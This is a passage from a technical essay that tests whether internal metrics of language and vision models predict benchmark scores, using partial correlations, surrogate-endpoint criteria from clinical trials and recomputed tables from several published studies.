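Correlation ignores errors of level and scale, so it isn't enough in the last step. Forecasts of 50, 60 and 70 for models that score 20, 25 and 30 have a correlation of 1, yet they miss by 30 to 40 points. A developer picking the best of several models needs only the right order and can use a rank correlation, but deciding whether a model is good enough to release also requires accurate forecasts of the scores themselves.

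The comparison between the two formulas measures incremental validity, which is what the metric adds to cheaper predictors. One way to express it is

$$G = 1-\frac{\sum_i \left(y_i-\hat y_i^{\,\text{with metric}}\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(y_i-\hat y_i^{\,\text{baseline}}\right)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the score of held-out model $i$ and each $\hat y_i$ is a forecast. If the metric reduces the typical error from 5 points to 4, $G$ is 0.36. On the models used for fitting, $G$ can't be negative, because a least-squares fit can always give a useless metric a coefficient of zero. On held-out models it can be, and a negative value means that the forecasts were better without the metric.

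The number of model families matters more than the number of models. Twenty held-out models from four families may be closer to four independent trials than to twenty, so the record of a metric that works on three families and fails on the fourth is much weaker than it looks on a plot of twenty points.

### A correlation of 0.8 that adds almost nothing

Model size is the most obvious rival to an internal metric, because larger models tend to score higher and many internal quantities also change with size. A partial correlation measures what remains of the relation between a metric $M$ and a score $Y$ after removing the part of each that a straight-line fit on size $S$ accounts for:

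$$r_{MY\cdot S} = \frac{r_{MY}-r_{MS}\,r_{YS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{MS}^2)(1-r_{YS}^2)}}$$

A metric might correlate 0.8 with scores across a large set of models, while size, on a logarithmic scale, correlates 0.9 with scores and 0.85 with the metric. After controlling for size, the partial correlation between the metric and scores is (0.8 − 0.9 × 0.85) / 0.23, or about 0.15. Squaring this shows that the metric accounts for about 2.3 percent of the variation in scores that size leaves unexplained. Adding the metric to size therefore raises the share of total variation explained from 81.0 to 81.4 percent.

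The table compares this metric, A, with two other invented ones, assuming that scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Forecasts from size alone would then have a typical error of 6.5 points.

| Metric | Correlation with score | Correlation with size | Partial correlation | Typical error using size and metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 6.5 points |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 4.4 points |
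| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.69 | 4.7 points |

Metrics A and B look equally good when plotted against scores, but only B improves the forecasts. Metric C looks nearly useless on such a plot, yet it adds far more to the forecasts than A because it contains information that model size doesn't.

These errors apply if the researcher knows the best formula exactly. In practice, adding metric A could make forecasts worse. As a rule of thumb for least-squares fits, an extra predictor reduces the expected error only if its squared partial correlation is greater than about $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of models in the fit. By this rule, the fit would need more than 40 models for metric A to reduce the expected error.

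Shmueli describes a real case of this kind. Netflix ran a contest offering a million dollars for better forecasts of its users' film ratings, and one of the leading teams tried adding information about each film, such as its actors and director. The team was sure that this information could explain some of the users' behavior, but found that it didn't improve the accuracy of a well-tuned system that already used the pattern of past ratings.

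Controlling for size alone is not enough if, for example, the metric also rises with the length of training. The researcher can instead fit both the metric and the scores on size, compute and loss, and then correlate the residuals. If that correlation is small, a buyer who already knows the size would learn almost nothing about the scores from the metric, but the property could still be important. Larger models might score higher because their experts specialize more, in which case controlling for size removes the effect of specialization too.

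### Good markers and poor stand-ins

Doctors use HbA1c, the share of hemoglobin that has glucose attached, to diagnose diabetes because it reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. It is more ambitious to use HbA1c as a surrogate endpoint, which stands in for the outcome that matters in a clinical trial, such as death or a heart attack. Investigators want surrogates because a marker that responds sooner, or in more patients, allows a shorter or smaller trial.

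Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A test of whether treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome. Let $\lambda_T(t\,|\,S,x)$ be the rate at which the outcome occurs at time $t$ among patients with surrogate history $S$ and treatment $x$. Prentice's two main criteria are

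$$\lambda_T(t\,|\,S,x)=\lambda_T(t\,|\,S) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_T(t\,|\,S)\neq\lambda_T(t)$$

The equation means that patients with the same surrogate history face the same risk whichever treatment they had, so any effect the treatments have on the outcome goes through the surrogate. The inequality means that the surrogate carries some information about risk. Prentice also excludes cases in which a treatment changes the surrogate in ways that cancel out and leave the average risk the same. A correlation between marker and outcome supports only the inequality.

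Whether a marker meets these criteria depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might be a suitable surrogate for coronary heart disease in a trial of drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol.

HbA1c failed as a surrogate in ACCORD, a trial of 10,251 patients with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of cardiovascular disease. Intensive treatment aimed for an HbA1c below 6 percent, and standard treatment for 7.0 to 7.9 percent. According to *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk*, intensive treatment lowered average HbA1c from 8.3 to 6.4 percent. But 257 patients in the intensive group died, compared with 203 in the standard group, and the investigators stopped this part of the trial early. *Glycemic control, HbA1c variability, and major cardiovascular adverse outcomes* reports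 that intensive treatment did not reduce deaths or nonfatal cardiovascular events.

*Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, a reanalysis, reports that intensive treatment protected patients once the analysis adjusts for those who switched treatments. That adjustment depends on statistical assumptions that the original comparison of randomized groups doesn't need. In the original comparison, the group with lower HbA1c had more deaths. HbA1c was still a sound measure of blood sugar in both groups, but a lower reading was not a reliable sign of a better treatment. The treatments may have affected survival in some way other than by lowering blood sugar, or pushing blood sugar so low may have harmed some patients.

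For a language model, a change in training is the equivalent of a treatment. A developer who chooses the training recipe with the higher specialization index, without running the benchmark, is using the index as a surrogate. Prentice's equation requires that models with the same index score equally well on average, whichever recipe produced them. This might hold if the recipes differ only in the penalty that balances the use of experts, but it would probably fail if they use different training datasets, because better data can raise scores without changing how the router distributes tokens.

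*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes Prentice's standard as very high and probably unrealistic. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* lists alternatives, including one that requires the surrogate to predict the outcome well and the treatment to affect the outcome only if it also affects the surrogate. Accurate forecasts of finished models' scores aren't enough to meet even this alternative, so a developer can't justify choosing between recipes by those forecasts alone.

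### What a diagnostic metric still owes

A metric used only for diagnosis must measure a model's present state correctly, and researchers can test this on cases whose state is already known. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a scale of attitudes toward the church, whose makers checked that church members and people who didn't attend scored differently. Attendance isn't the same as attitude, so some overlap between the groups was expected, but finding no difference would have cast serious doubt on the scale.

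Neural network researchers have an advantage here because they can build the known cases. For example, they could take one layer of a mixture-of-experts model and replace every expert with a copy of the same one, leaving the router alone. All the experts in that layer would then have identical skills, but the layer's routing specialization and isolation on a fixed text would not change, because its router would still receive the same inputs.

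Known cases must also distinguish between rival interpretations. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training text contains only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that is active for these doctors could represent either the profession or the gender. No example from that text would show which, but a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor would. An index of subject specialization needs a similar test if each subject in its data has its own question format.

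A diagnosis has to be reliable as well, meaning that repeated measurements agree. A researcher can compute the index on two halves of the same body of text, or with different random draws, and check that models differ from each other by more than the repeats do. The routing stiffness score fails this kind of check, because its value halves each time the number of random draws doubles. Poor reliability also limits prediction. If $\rho_M$ and $\rho_Y$ are the reliabilities of the metric and the benchmark, each expressed as the correlation between two repeats across models, then random measurement error shrinks a true correlation to

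$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_M\,\rho_Y}$$

With reliabilities of 0.5 for the metric and 0.9 for the benchmark, even a perfect relation would appear as a correlation of about 0.67.

Sometimes a metric's formula is enough to show that it doesn't measure what its name says, as with the stiffness score. Cronbach and Meehl cite tests of empathy that scored how well a judge predicted another person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended partly on how the judge saw people in general, so they couldn't serve as evidence of insight into a particular person.

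### Can a diagnostic claim be refuted?

A proponent of a diagnostic metric should also state in advance which result would show the metric to be wrong. Otherwise the proponent can count a correlation with benchmark scores as support, but dismiss the lack of one by saying that the metric is diagnostic, not predictive.

When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl write, the test may not measure the property, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the study may have tested the prediction poorly. They allow the investigator to revise the test or the theory, but then require new data, because the revision might fit only the peculiarities of the first sample. They add that nobody can keep claiming that a test measures a property "in the face of recurrent negative results". A researcher who adopts the diagnostic reading after seeing weak correlations would therefore have to support that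 reading with new evidence.

The best reply is that a forecast may fail even when the measurement is sound. Anyone who expects a specialization index to rise with benchmark scores assumes both that the index measures specialization and that specialization helps performance. If the correlation is missing, the second assumption may be false. Cronbach and Meehl make a similar point about intelligence tests, which psychologists first valued because the results agreed with teachers' judgments. By 1955, if three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, psychologists would look for what had affected the child's schoolwork or the teachers' opinions rather than conclude that the test had failed.

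The strength of this reply depends on the separate evidence for the measurement. A weak correlation with benchmarks need not discredit a metric that has passed checks on known cases that it could have failed, but it does discredit one supported mainly by its expected link with performance. Lee and colleagues likewise expect claims about a model's internals to predict what will happen under new conditions. By this standard, a diagnosis must also predict something, such as which experts will be active on an unfamiliar legal text, though it need not predict a benchmark score.

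Accepting the reply also restricts how developers may use the metric. Until the evidence is available, Cronbach and Meehl would let a test be used at most to suggest conclusions that other evidence must confirm. A sudden fall in an index could therefore justify inspecting a training run, but not abandoning it.

Wang and colleagues still claim that specialization is necessary for performance, which is a claim about benchmark scores and not only a diagnosis. If they could choose the claim's thresholds after seeing the results, it would be as hard to refute as a diagnosis with no stated test.

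## How well have internal metrics predicted performance?

Researchers tried to predict a network's performance from its internals before large language models existed. Their usual target was the generalization gap, the difference between a network's accuracy on its training data and on new data of the same kind. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested how well more than 40 measures ranked image classifiers by this gap. The study trained over 10,000 classifiers with different settings, such as depth and learning rate. Measures of sharpness, which reflect how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly, did well on average, while several measures based on the size of the weights did badly.

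A measure can predict generalization well on average but fail consistently in some settings. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) therefore judged measures by their worst results across many changes of setting, and found that every measure failed under some change. Studies from 2025 and 2026 use larger models and different metrics, but few test the worst case.

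### Rank correlations over 260 vision models

Arputharaj and colleagues froze each of their 260 vision models, ran a dataset's images through it, fitted a simple linear classifier to the final activations, and measured the classifier's accuracy on test images. They then correlated this accuracy with seven label-free metrics.

The most successful was intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many coordinates it takes to describe where the activations lie. For each image $i$ out of $N$, the estimate uses the distances $r_1(i)$ and $r_2(i)$ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors:

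$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln\left(r_2(i)/r_1(i)\right)}$$

An activation's second-nearest neighbor is typically twice as far away as its nearest if the activations lie along a line, but only about 4 percent farther if they lie in 20 dimensions. Models with a lower intrinsic dimension tended to score higher on all six datasets, but the rank correlation between intrinsic dimension and score ranged from −0.76 for recognizing flowers to −0.18 for recognizing scenes.

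Other metrics worked for some kinds of model. RankMe measures how many directions the activations effectively use, and Self-Cluster measures how much the activations bunch together. Higher RankMe and lower Self-Cluster should go with better performance. The table counts statistically significant correlations in the expected direction. "Self-supervised" models learned from images without labels.

| Metric | All models pooled | Within one architecture | Self-supervised models | Supervised models |
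|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 6 of 6 | 16 of 24 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| RankMe | 5 of 6 | 23 of 24 | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Self-Cluster | 3 of 6 | 10 of 24 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Which metric looks best depends on how the models are grouped. RankMe is the most consistent within an architecture, although its pooled correlations are only 0.09 to 0.46. Self-Cluster predicts performance for self-supervised models but not at all for supervised ones. The sample had 209 supervised models and only 32 self-supervised ones, so a shortage of supervised models doesn't explain the failure.

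RankMe's record within architectures is probably due in large part to model width. The metric can't exceed the number of values in the final activation vector, and within an architecture the wider models are usually the larger ones. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided RankMe by this number, the result correlated significantly with accuracy in only nine of the 24 comparisons, and the correlation was negative in eight of those. Dividing by width is a crude correction, but the result suggests that RankMe adds little information beyond a model's width. The researchers used a better test for intrinsic dimension, controlling for the number of parameters. Intrinsic dimension remained significant on five of the six datasets, which is evidence that it improves predictions based on parameter count alone.

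The condition number, which is the ratio of the activations' largest singular value to their smallest, correlated 0.55 with a linear classifier's accuracy on satellite images. Most of its correlations across the datasets vanished when the researchers instead classified each image by its nearest neighbor. The condition number affects the equations that produce the linear classifier, so it had mostly been predicting how well that method worked rather than how good the model was.

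Arputharaj and colleagues tested statistical significance more carefully than most, resampling groups of related models instead of single models. But they didn't fit a formula on some models and use it to forecast the accuracy of others, so their results describe these 260 models.

### A correlation of 0.92 in language models

Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, report a much stronger relation. They examined 20 open language models to see whether each piece of knowledge depends on its own small set of parameters. Their test has ten multiple-choice questions on each of 525 Wikipedia topics. For each topic, they looked for units in the model's feed-forward networks that responded differently to questions on that topic than to questions on five unrelated topics. They switched off the units with the largest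 differences and asked all the questions again. The parameter specialization score is

$$PSS = \frac{\left|A_{\text{other}} - A_{\text{topic}}\right|}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

where $A_{\text{topic}}$ and $A_{\text{other}}$ are the accuracies on the chosen topic and the unrelated ones with the units switched off, and $A_{\text{before}}$ is the original accuracy. Hong and colleagues averaged the score over five versions, which switched off between 10 and 50 percent of the units.

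Across the 20 models, the score correlated 0.92 with accuracy on the same set of questions. The score is itself computed from the model's answers, so this accuracy is not a separate outcome. A model that only guesses gets about 25 percent of four-option questions right whichever units are off, so its score is near 0. A more accurate model has more accuracy to lose. If switching off the units reduces accuracy on the topic to guessing and leaves the other topics unchanged, the score is $1 - 0.25/A_{\text{before}}$, which is 0.17 for a model that starts at 30 percent accuracy and 0.69 for one that starts at 80 percent. Published scores for the Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2 models are far below this ceiling, so it can't explain the whole correlation.

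Model size is another possible explanation. Hong and colleagues give separate results for five Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The accuracy of these five has a correlation of 0.95 with the specialization score, but also 0.93 with the logarithm of model size. Models with high scores also tended to be more recent. The figure of 0.92 was calculated without controlling for size or release date.

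One pair of models seems to contradict the trend. On ten popular topics, LLaMA2-7B has a higher specialization score than Qwen2-7B (0.67 against 0.124) but lower accuracy (60 percent against 72). A score of 0.67 is above the maximum for a model with 60 percent accuracy, so it may be a misprint for 0.067.

Hong and colleagues also fine-tuned these two models on texts about the ten topics. When they trained only the units that responded most strongly to a topic, LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy rose to 67 percent, compared with 63 percent when they trained all the units. Its specialization score rose too, and they conclude that specialization improves the use of knowledge. But the spreads they report around these averages are several times larger than the differences. Specialization also wasn't the only difference between the versions, because different weights learned the new material in each.

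### Following one model through training

Size and architecture can't explain a correlation between checkpoints of a single model, since they don't change during training. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models*, followed GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M as they learned grammar. They used pairs of sentences such as "The author laughs loudly" and "The author laugh loudly", and subtracted the model's activations for the ungrammatical sentence from those for the grammatical one. For a given type of error $p$ and layer $l$, their Syntactic Sensitivity Index is

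$$SSI_p^{(l)} = \text{Intra}_p^{(l)} - \text{Inter}_p^{(l)}$$

The first term is the average cosine similarity between the difference vectors for that type of error, and the second is their average similarity to the vectors for other types. The index is high when a model responds to, say, every agreement error in the same distinctive way.

Accuracy here means the share of pairs in which the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher average log-probability per token. The index and accuracy changed together during training, and the relation was statistically significant for both GPT-2 and Pythia. However, Duan and colleagues measured both as distances from their values at the final checkpoint. Anything that moves steadily toward its final value would show a similar relation, including the number of training steps completed. Developers also can't calculate these distances until training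 has finished, so they can't use them as forecasts.

To check that the index picks out parts that matter, the team switched off about 5 percent of GPT-2's neurons, the ones that responded most consistently to grammatical errors. This raised perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, by an average of 631 points on grammatical sentences. Switching off the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. The selected neurons are clearly important, but such a large increase suggests that the model became much worse at predicting text in general, so it isn't good evidence that these neurons have a role specific to grammar.

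The index is harder to use for comparing different models. A GPT-2 trained on a larger dataset had higher values for agreement between nouns and words like "this", but lower values for irregular word forms. Duan and colleagues point out that a lower value doesn't necessarily mean a weaker grasp of the rule, because the model may represent it in a more distributed way. If so, it is unclear whether a model with a higher value should be expected to perform better.

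Hong and colleagues' specialization score was a poor early sign of a capability. Across ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on a factual-knowledge benchmark improved noticeably between steps 310,000 and 510,000, while the score stayed below 0.1. Specialization became pronounced only after step 610,000.

### Which layer to measure

A metric may be related to performance in only some of a language model's dozens of layers. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on comparing numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models gave the right answer only 50 to 70 percent of the time. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recover the answer from a model's activations, were right 93.5 to 98.9 percent of the time, so the information was present even when the model answered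 wrongly.

Only probes on later layers are this accurate. Probes on the first three layers did much worse, but their average quality correlated strongly with how well the models answered. For the later layers, the correlation between probe accuracy and the models' own accuracy, calculated from the published figures, is only about 0.45, which could easily arise by chance with seven models. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that the representations in later layers form too late to help with the answer. This is plausible, but they would have to show that probe quality in the same three layers, out of about thirty, also predicts accuracy in new models.

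The models' scores also depended on the prompt, which contained one worked example. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B scored close to 50 percent because they almost always chose the second number, whatever its value. After ordinary fine-tuning on the task, they reached 94 and 96 percent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started more than 13 points ahead of both but reached only 84 percent. A metric that ranks the original models correctly could therefore predict poorly which one will do best after fine-tuning.

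Yuchi and colleagues added the probe's error to the fine-tuning loss to test whether better internal representations improve the answers. Average accuracy rose from 91.6 to 94.8 percent, and six of the seven models improved. This supports some kind of causal link. But the probe was attached about 90 percent of the way through each model, so the result doesn't show that accuracy depends on the quality of the first three layers, which had tracked performance. The probe also gave the model extra training on the right answers, which might have helped in other ways.

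### The shape of the weights

Some metrics don't require running the model. A weight matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and in trained networks the largest of these amounts often follow a rough power law. Earlier work treats a power-law exponent $\alpha$ between 2 and 6 as a sign that the matrix is well trained. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this exponent in *Benchmark Shadows* to study models that do well on benchmarks without a matching improvement in broader ability. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model from scratch under four conditions, on about 1.2 trillion tokens each time.

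| Training condition | Matrices with α between 2 and 6 at the end |
|---|---|
| Diverse data | 78.6% |
| The same data, with a learning rate that stays high | 61.2% |
| Diverse data, but the first half repeats a tenth of its samples ten times | 81.3% |
| Diverse data, but with the first half rewritten in more common words and forms | 77.2% |

The learning rate had by far the largest effect. Zou and colleagues argue that the rewritten data left lasting damage, but the percentages fit a total of 224 matrices, so the gap between 78.6 and 77.2 percent is three matrices, which ordinary variation between training runs might produce. The run with repeated data, which they designed as a harmful condition, finished with more matrices in the healthy range than the run with diverse data. Their stronger evidence of lasting effects is that the rewritten data left unusual values of $\alpha$ in individual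 layers near the top of the network.

The main results for these four runs are weight statistics, not benchmark scores, so they show how training affects the metric but not whether the metric predicts performance. Zou and colleagues looked at performance in three released vision-language models, each with about 4 billion parameters. Qwen3-VL did well on the widest range of tasks but had the lowest share of matrices in the healthy range, at 69.1 percent. AndesVL, which did well on reading charts and documents but badly on several reasoning tests, had 69.6 percent, and InternVL3.5 had 73.2 percent.

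Another experiment gave more direct evidence against the metric. When Zou and colleagues removed duplicated instructions from a vision-language model's training data, scores rose in four of five groups of benchmarks, but the share of matrices in the healthy range fell from 61.6 to 58.9 percent. They conclude that the overall share is too coarse and that individual layers are more informative. Some evidence supports this, since one part of the attention modules showed the clearest differences both in their own runs and in the released models. But three models are too few to establish which pattern in those layers accompanies good performance, and Zou and colleagues describe this part of their work as correlational.

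### Early warnings of failed training

Developers of mixture-of-experts models have a practical reason to want forecasts, since a failing training run can waste weeks of computing. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Geometric Metrics for MoE Specialization*, propose one metric to track specialization and another to predict failure. With $n$ experts, and $p_i$ as the average routing probability of expert $i$, the Fisher Specialization Index is

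$$FSI = 2\arccos\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{p_i/n}\right)$$

This measures how far the router's average behavior is from using all experts evenly. Like the routing specialization index in DBES, it is therefore highest when every token goes to a single expert.

On small models with eight experts and artificial data, the index had a correlation of 0.91 with accuracy, compared with 0.68 for the entropy of the routing distribution. Guo and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.89 with perplexity in language models, where lower perplexity is better. The main language-model comparison covers four models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Across those four, the logarithm of the parameter count alone has a correlation of −0.998 with perplexity, which leaves almost no variation in perplexity for the index to explain.

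Guo and colleagues' advice for using the index doesn't match its formula. They recommend reaching at least 60 percent of the maximum value, and report that models with 8 to 64 experts reach 57 to 78 percent. Their formula gives a maximum of $2\arccos(1/\sqrt{n})$, which is 2.42 for 8 experts and 2.89 for 64. Against that maximum, the same models reach only 34 to 45 percent, so a developer who followed the advice would treat all of them as under-specialized.

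The metric for predicting failure, the Fisher Heterogeneity Score, has a better record. It uses Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's predictions depend on each parameter. The score is a measure of how much the experts differ in Fisher information, divided by its value at the start of training. A score above 1 a tenth of the way through training counts as a warning. In 100 runs, 87 percent of the warnings were correct, and the warnings caught 85 percent of the failures.

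Guo and colleagues compare the heterogeneity score with validation loss using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. The heterogeneity score reached 0.89 and a rule based on loss reached 0.72. The score is a forecast, because it is measured long before the outcome. But the loss rule was a weak baseline, because it predicted failure only if the loss was clearly rising or if an extrapolation put it at more than 1.5 times its current value. It would miss a run whose loss levels off too high. A stronger baseline would compare each run's early loss with that of successful runs at the same stage.

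The theory behind the score is also inconsistent. Guo and colleagues describe large differences between experts as a sign of healthy specialization, and argue in a proof that growing differences push the score below 1. That is impossible because the differences are the numerator of the score. Elsewhere they give a more coherent explanation: random noise makes experts look very different at the start, and healthy training reduces this noise. The warnings may still work, but without a settled explanation it is hard to know whether they would work for a new architecture.

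The most successful response to a warning was to reset the experts' weights and halve the balancing penalty, which Guo and colleagues report rescued 87 percent of the runs. They give no recovery rate for runs that continued unchanged. If 13 percent of warnings are false alarms, some of the rescued runs would have succeeded anyway.

### Loss and compute as rivals

Developers already record loss during training, so an internal metric is worth computing only if it predicts performance better than loss does. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tested how well loss and training compute predict scores on 12 benchmarks. Their 130 experiments at Apple included models with up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted formulas to the smaller training runs and used them to predict the scores of models trained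 with up to 6.7 times as much compute as the largest of those runs.

Loss tracked accuracy closely. Curves based on loss, or on related quantities such as the probability that the model gives to the right answer, had an $R^2$ above 0.95. Earlier researchers had used this relation to make forecasts in two stages, first predicting a larger model's loss from its compute and then its accuracy from the loss. Krajewski and colleagues compared this with a direct formula,

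$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $C$ is the training compute and $Q$ is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0. Each benchmark has its own $A$ and $\alpha$ (this $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the exponent for weight matrices). Suppose a model scores 40 percent and $\alpha$ is 0.2. Ten times the compute multiplies $-\ln Q$ by 0.63, so the forecast is 56 percent.

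The direct formula's predictions for the larger models were off by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for the two versions of the two-stage method. A more flexible direct formula fitted the smaller models better than the simple one but predicted the larger models less accurately, with an error of 2.0 points.

Loss may still be a good predictor for a model that already exists, because a developer can measure it directly. The two-stage method has to forecast the loss first, and Krajewski and colleagues attribute its larger errors to mistakes that accumulate over the two steps. But the results set a high standard for internal metrics. If all the models share a training recipe, compute alone can forecast their scores to within about two points, and it is trivial to calculate.

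The forecasts are much less reliable when the training recipe changes. Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on C4, which is general web text, instead of a mixture that included code and mathematics. The new models stayed at chance on code and mathematics tests across a wide range of training budgets, whereas a formula fitted to the original mixture would have forecast steady improvement. The team also used only one architecture, without experts, so its forecasts may not be as accurate for mixture-of-experts models. An internal metric would add the most to these forecasts when models have had similar amounts of compute but different data or designs.

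### Within families and across them

Of the internal metrics above, only the Fisher Heterogeneity Score predicted an outcome before it happened, in runs with broadly similar training. The results for the other metrics show how each metric was related to a score in models where both were already known.

Internal metrics often correlate more strongly with performance among closely related models. RankMe correlated with accuracy in nearly every comparison within an architecture, but only weakly once Arputharaj and colleagues pooled the architectures. Duan and colleagues' syntax index had almost the same profile across layers in GPT-2 models with different random starting weights, with an average correlation of 0.98. The average between GPT-2 and Pythia models was only 0.66, so a value that is normal for one family could be unusual for another.

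A metric that predicts performance within a model family may also just be tracking size or training time, because related models often differ mainly in those. Size probably explains much of RankMe's predictive success, and possibly that of the parameter specialization score within the Qwen1.5 family. The problem is worst for checkpoints from a single run, because almost everything about the model changes as training proceeds.

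Intrinsic dimension is an exception to the pattern. It correlated with accuracy on all six datasets in the pooled sample, but on only two for ResNets, a common type of image model. Part of the pooled correlation may therefore come from differences between architectures, which would not help someone choose among ResNets.

A buyer often has to choose between models of similar size from different developers, where neither parameter count nor a family's scaling curve is enough to predict which will perform better. Yuchi and colleagues' study of seven models comes closest to this situation. Its early-layer probes tracked performance on one narrow task, but nobody has yet shown that they would rank an eighth model correctly.

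## What does it mean when the correlation differs from one task domain to another?

The indices in DBES correlated with scores on some benchmarks and not on others. Wang and colleagues write that "this heterogeneity confirms that specialization is a diagnostic dimension" and not a universal predictor of performance. Heterogeneity is variation in a correlation across domains beyond what sampling error would produce. Correlations can vary across domains for many reasons, most of them unrelated to diagnosis.

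### The published correlations

For this part of the study, Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.6. They left out Qwen3-30B because its small number of active parameters limits its scores. They took the benchmark scores from developers' reports. The benchmarks were AIME 2025 (30 competition mathematics problems), LiveCodeBench (programming), Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench (repairs to real software). They had no SWE-bench score for Qwen3-235B.

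The scores and the routing logs therefore come from different runs. Wang and colleagues cut off each answer at 1,024 tokens. Qwen, which develops the Qwen3 models, allowed up to 81,920 tokens on reasoning and coding tasks, and DeepSeek allowed about 64,000. On a hard problem, the indices may describe only the beginning of an answer like the one that earned the score.

The paper is inconsistent about the direction of several correlations. Its main text reports that routing specialization and the routing stiffness score both correlate strongly and positively with performance in mathematics and code, but its appendix calls the stiffness score a strong negative indicator, with a correlation of −0.34. The appendix also gives a correlation of −0.57 for n-gram expertise over ten tokens, which the captions list as a positive predictor. It also says that specialization "directly translates to superior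 performance" and cites DeepSeek-R1's competitive results in support, although DeepSeek-R1 has the lowest routing specialization of all the models.

The published tables give eleven pairs of an index and a score across three models and four benchmarks. Treating each pair as a separate point reproduces both negative coefficients, −0.3411 and −0.5675, to four decimal places. Each coefficient therefore mixes differences between models with differences between benchmarks, and neither describes a single domain.

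### Separating the benchmarks

The same tables allow a separate calculation for each benchmark that has scores for all three models. Each cell below gives routing specialization, then the score in percent.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-R1 | GLM-4.6 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 0.74, 81.5 | 0.24, 70.0 | 0.35, 93.9 | 0.19 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.64, 74.1 | 0.21, 68.7 | 0.30, 82.8 | 0.07 |
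| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.49, 18.2 | 0.10, 17.7 | 0.15, 17.2 | 0.80 |

On AIME, average specialization is 0.443 and the average score is 81.8. The three models' departures from these averages are 0.297, −0.203 and −0.093 for specialization, and −0.3, −11.8 and 12.1 for the score. Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives 1.18. The squared departures add up to 0.138 and 285.7, so

$$r = \frac{1.18}{\sqrt{0.138 \times 285.7}} \approx 0.19$$

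Mathematics and code have the two weakest correlations, although the main text reports strong positive correlations for both. The strong one is on Humanity's Last Exam, where the best and worst models differ by only one percentage point.

Pooling all nine points gives a correlation of 0.40, higher than on two of the three benchmarks. To see why, we can split the sums in the calculation exactly into a part from variation within the benchmarks and a part from differences between benchmark averages.

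| Source of variation | Sum of products | Squares, specialization | Squares, score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within AIME 2025 | 1.18 | 0.138 | 285.7 | 0.19 |
| Within LiveCodeBench | 0.21 | 0.103 | 101.2 | 0.07 |
| Within Humanity's Last Exam | 0.17 | 0.090 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Within all three together | 1.56 | 0.331 | 387.5 | 0.14 |
| Between benchmark averages | 20.86 | 0.061 | 7,458.6 | 0.98 |
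| All nine points | 22.42 | 0.392 | 7,846.1 | 0.40 |

About 93 percent of the pooled sum of products comes from differences between the benchmarks. All three models have both their lowest scores and their least concentrated routing on Humanity's Last Exam, which produces a correlation that doesn't show which model is better. Centering each benchmark on its own average removes this effect and leaves a correlation of 0.14.

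Even these small correlations depend on two scores that seem to belong to other versions of the models. Wang and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1-0528, which NVIDIA hosts. NVIDIA lists its AIME 2025 score as 87.5 and the original DeepSeek-R1's as 70.0. For Qwen3-235B, the 81.5 belongs to an earlier release than the published scores of 18.2 and 74.1 on the other two benchmarks. Those scores are for the 2507 release, and Qwen's page gives that release 92.3 on AIME 2025. Correcting only DeepSeek's score changes the AIME correlation from 0.19 to −0.73, and correcting both changes it to 0.47.

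Adding a fourth model, Qwen3-30B, has a similar effect. With the routing of its Thinking version, the correlations become −0.08 on AIME, −0.38 on LiveCodeBench and −0.48 on Humanity's Last Exam. Wang and colleagues had a sensible reason to leave it out, since its size could also explain its low scores. But a correlation that changes sign when one model is added is too unstable to interpret in any domain.

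### When pooling reverses the trend

The stiffness score correlates positively with performance on every benchmark, but negatively when the benchmarks are pooled. With the published values at 500 random draws, the correlation is 0.86 on AIME, 0.99 on LiveCodeBench and 0.31 on Humanity's Last Exam. On SWE-bench, GLM-4.6 has both the higher stiffness score and the higher benchmark score. The pooled correlation is −0.34, but it becomes 0.65 when the values are first centered within each benchmark. This may explain why the main text and the appendix report opposite signs.

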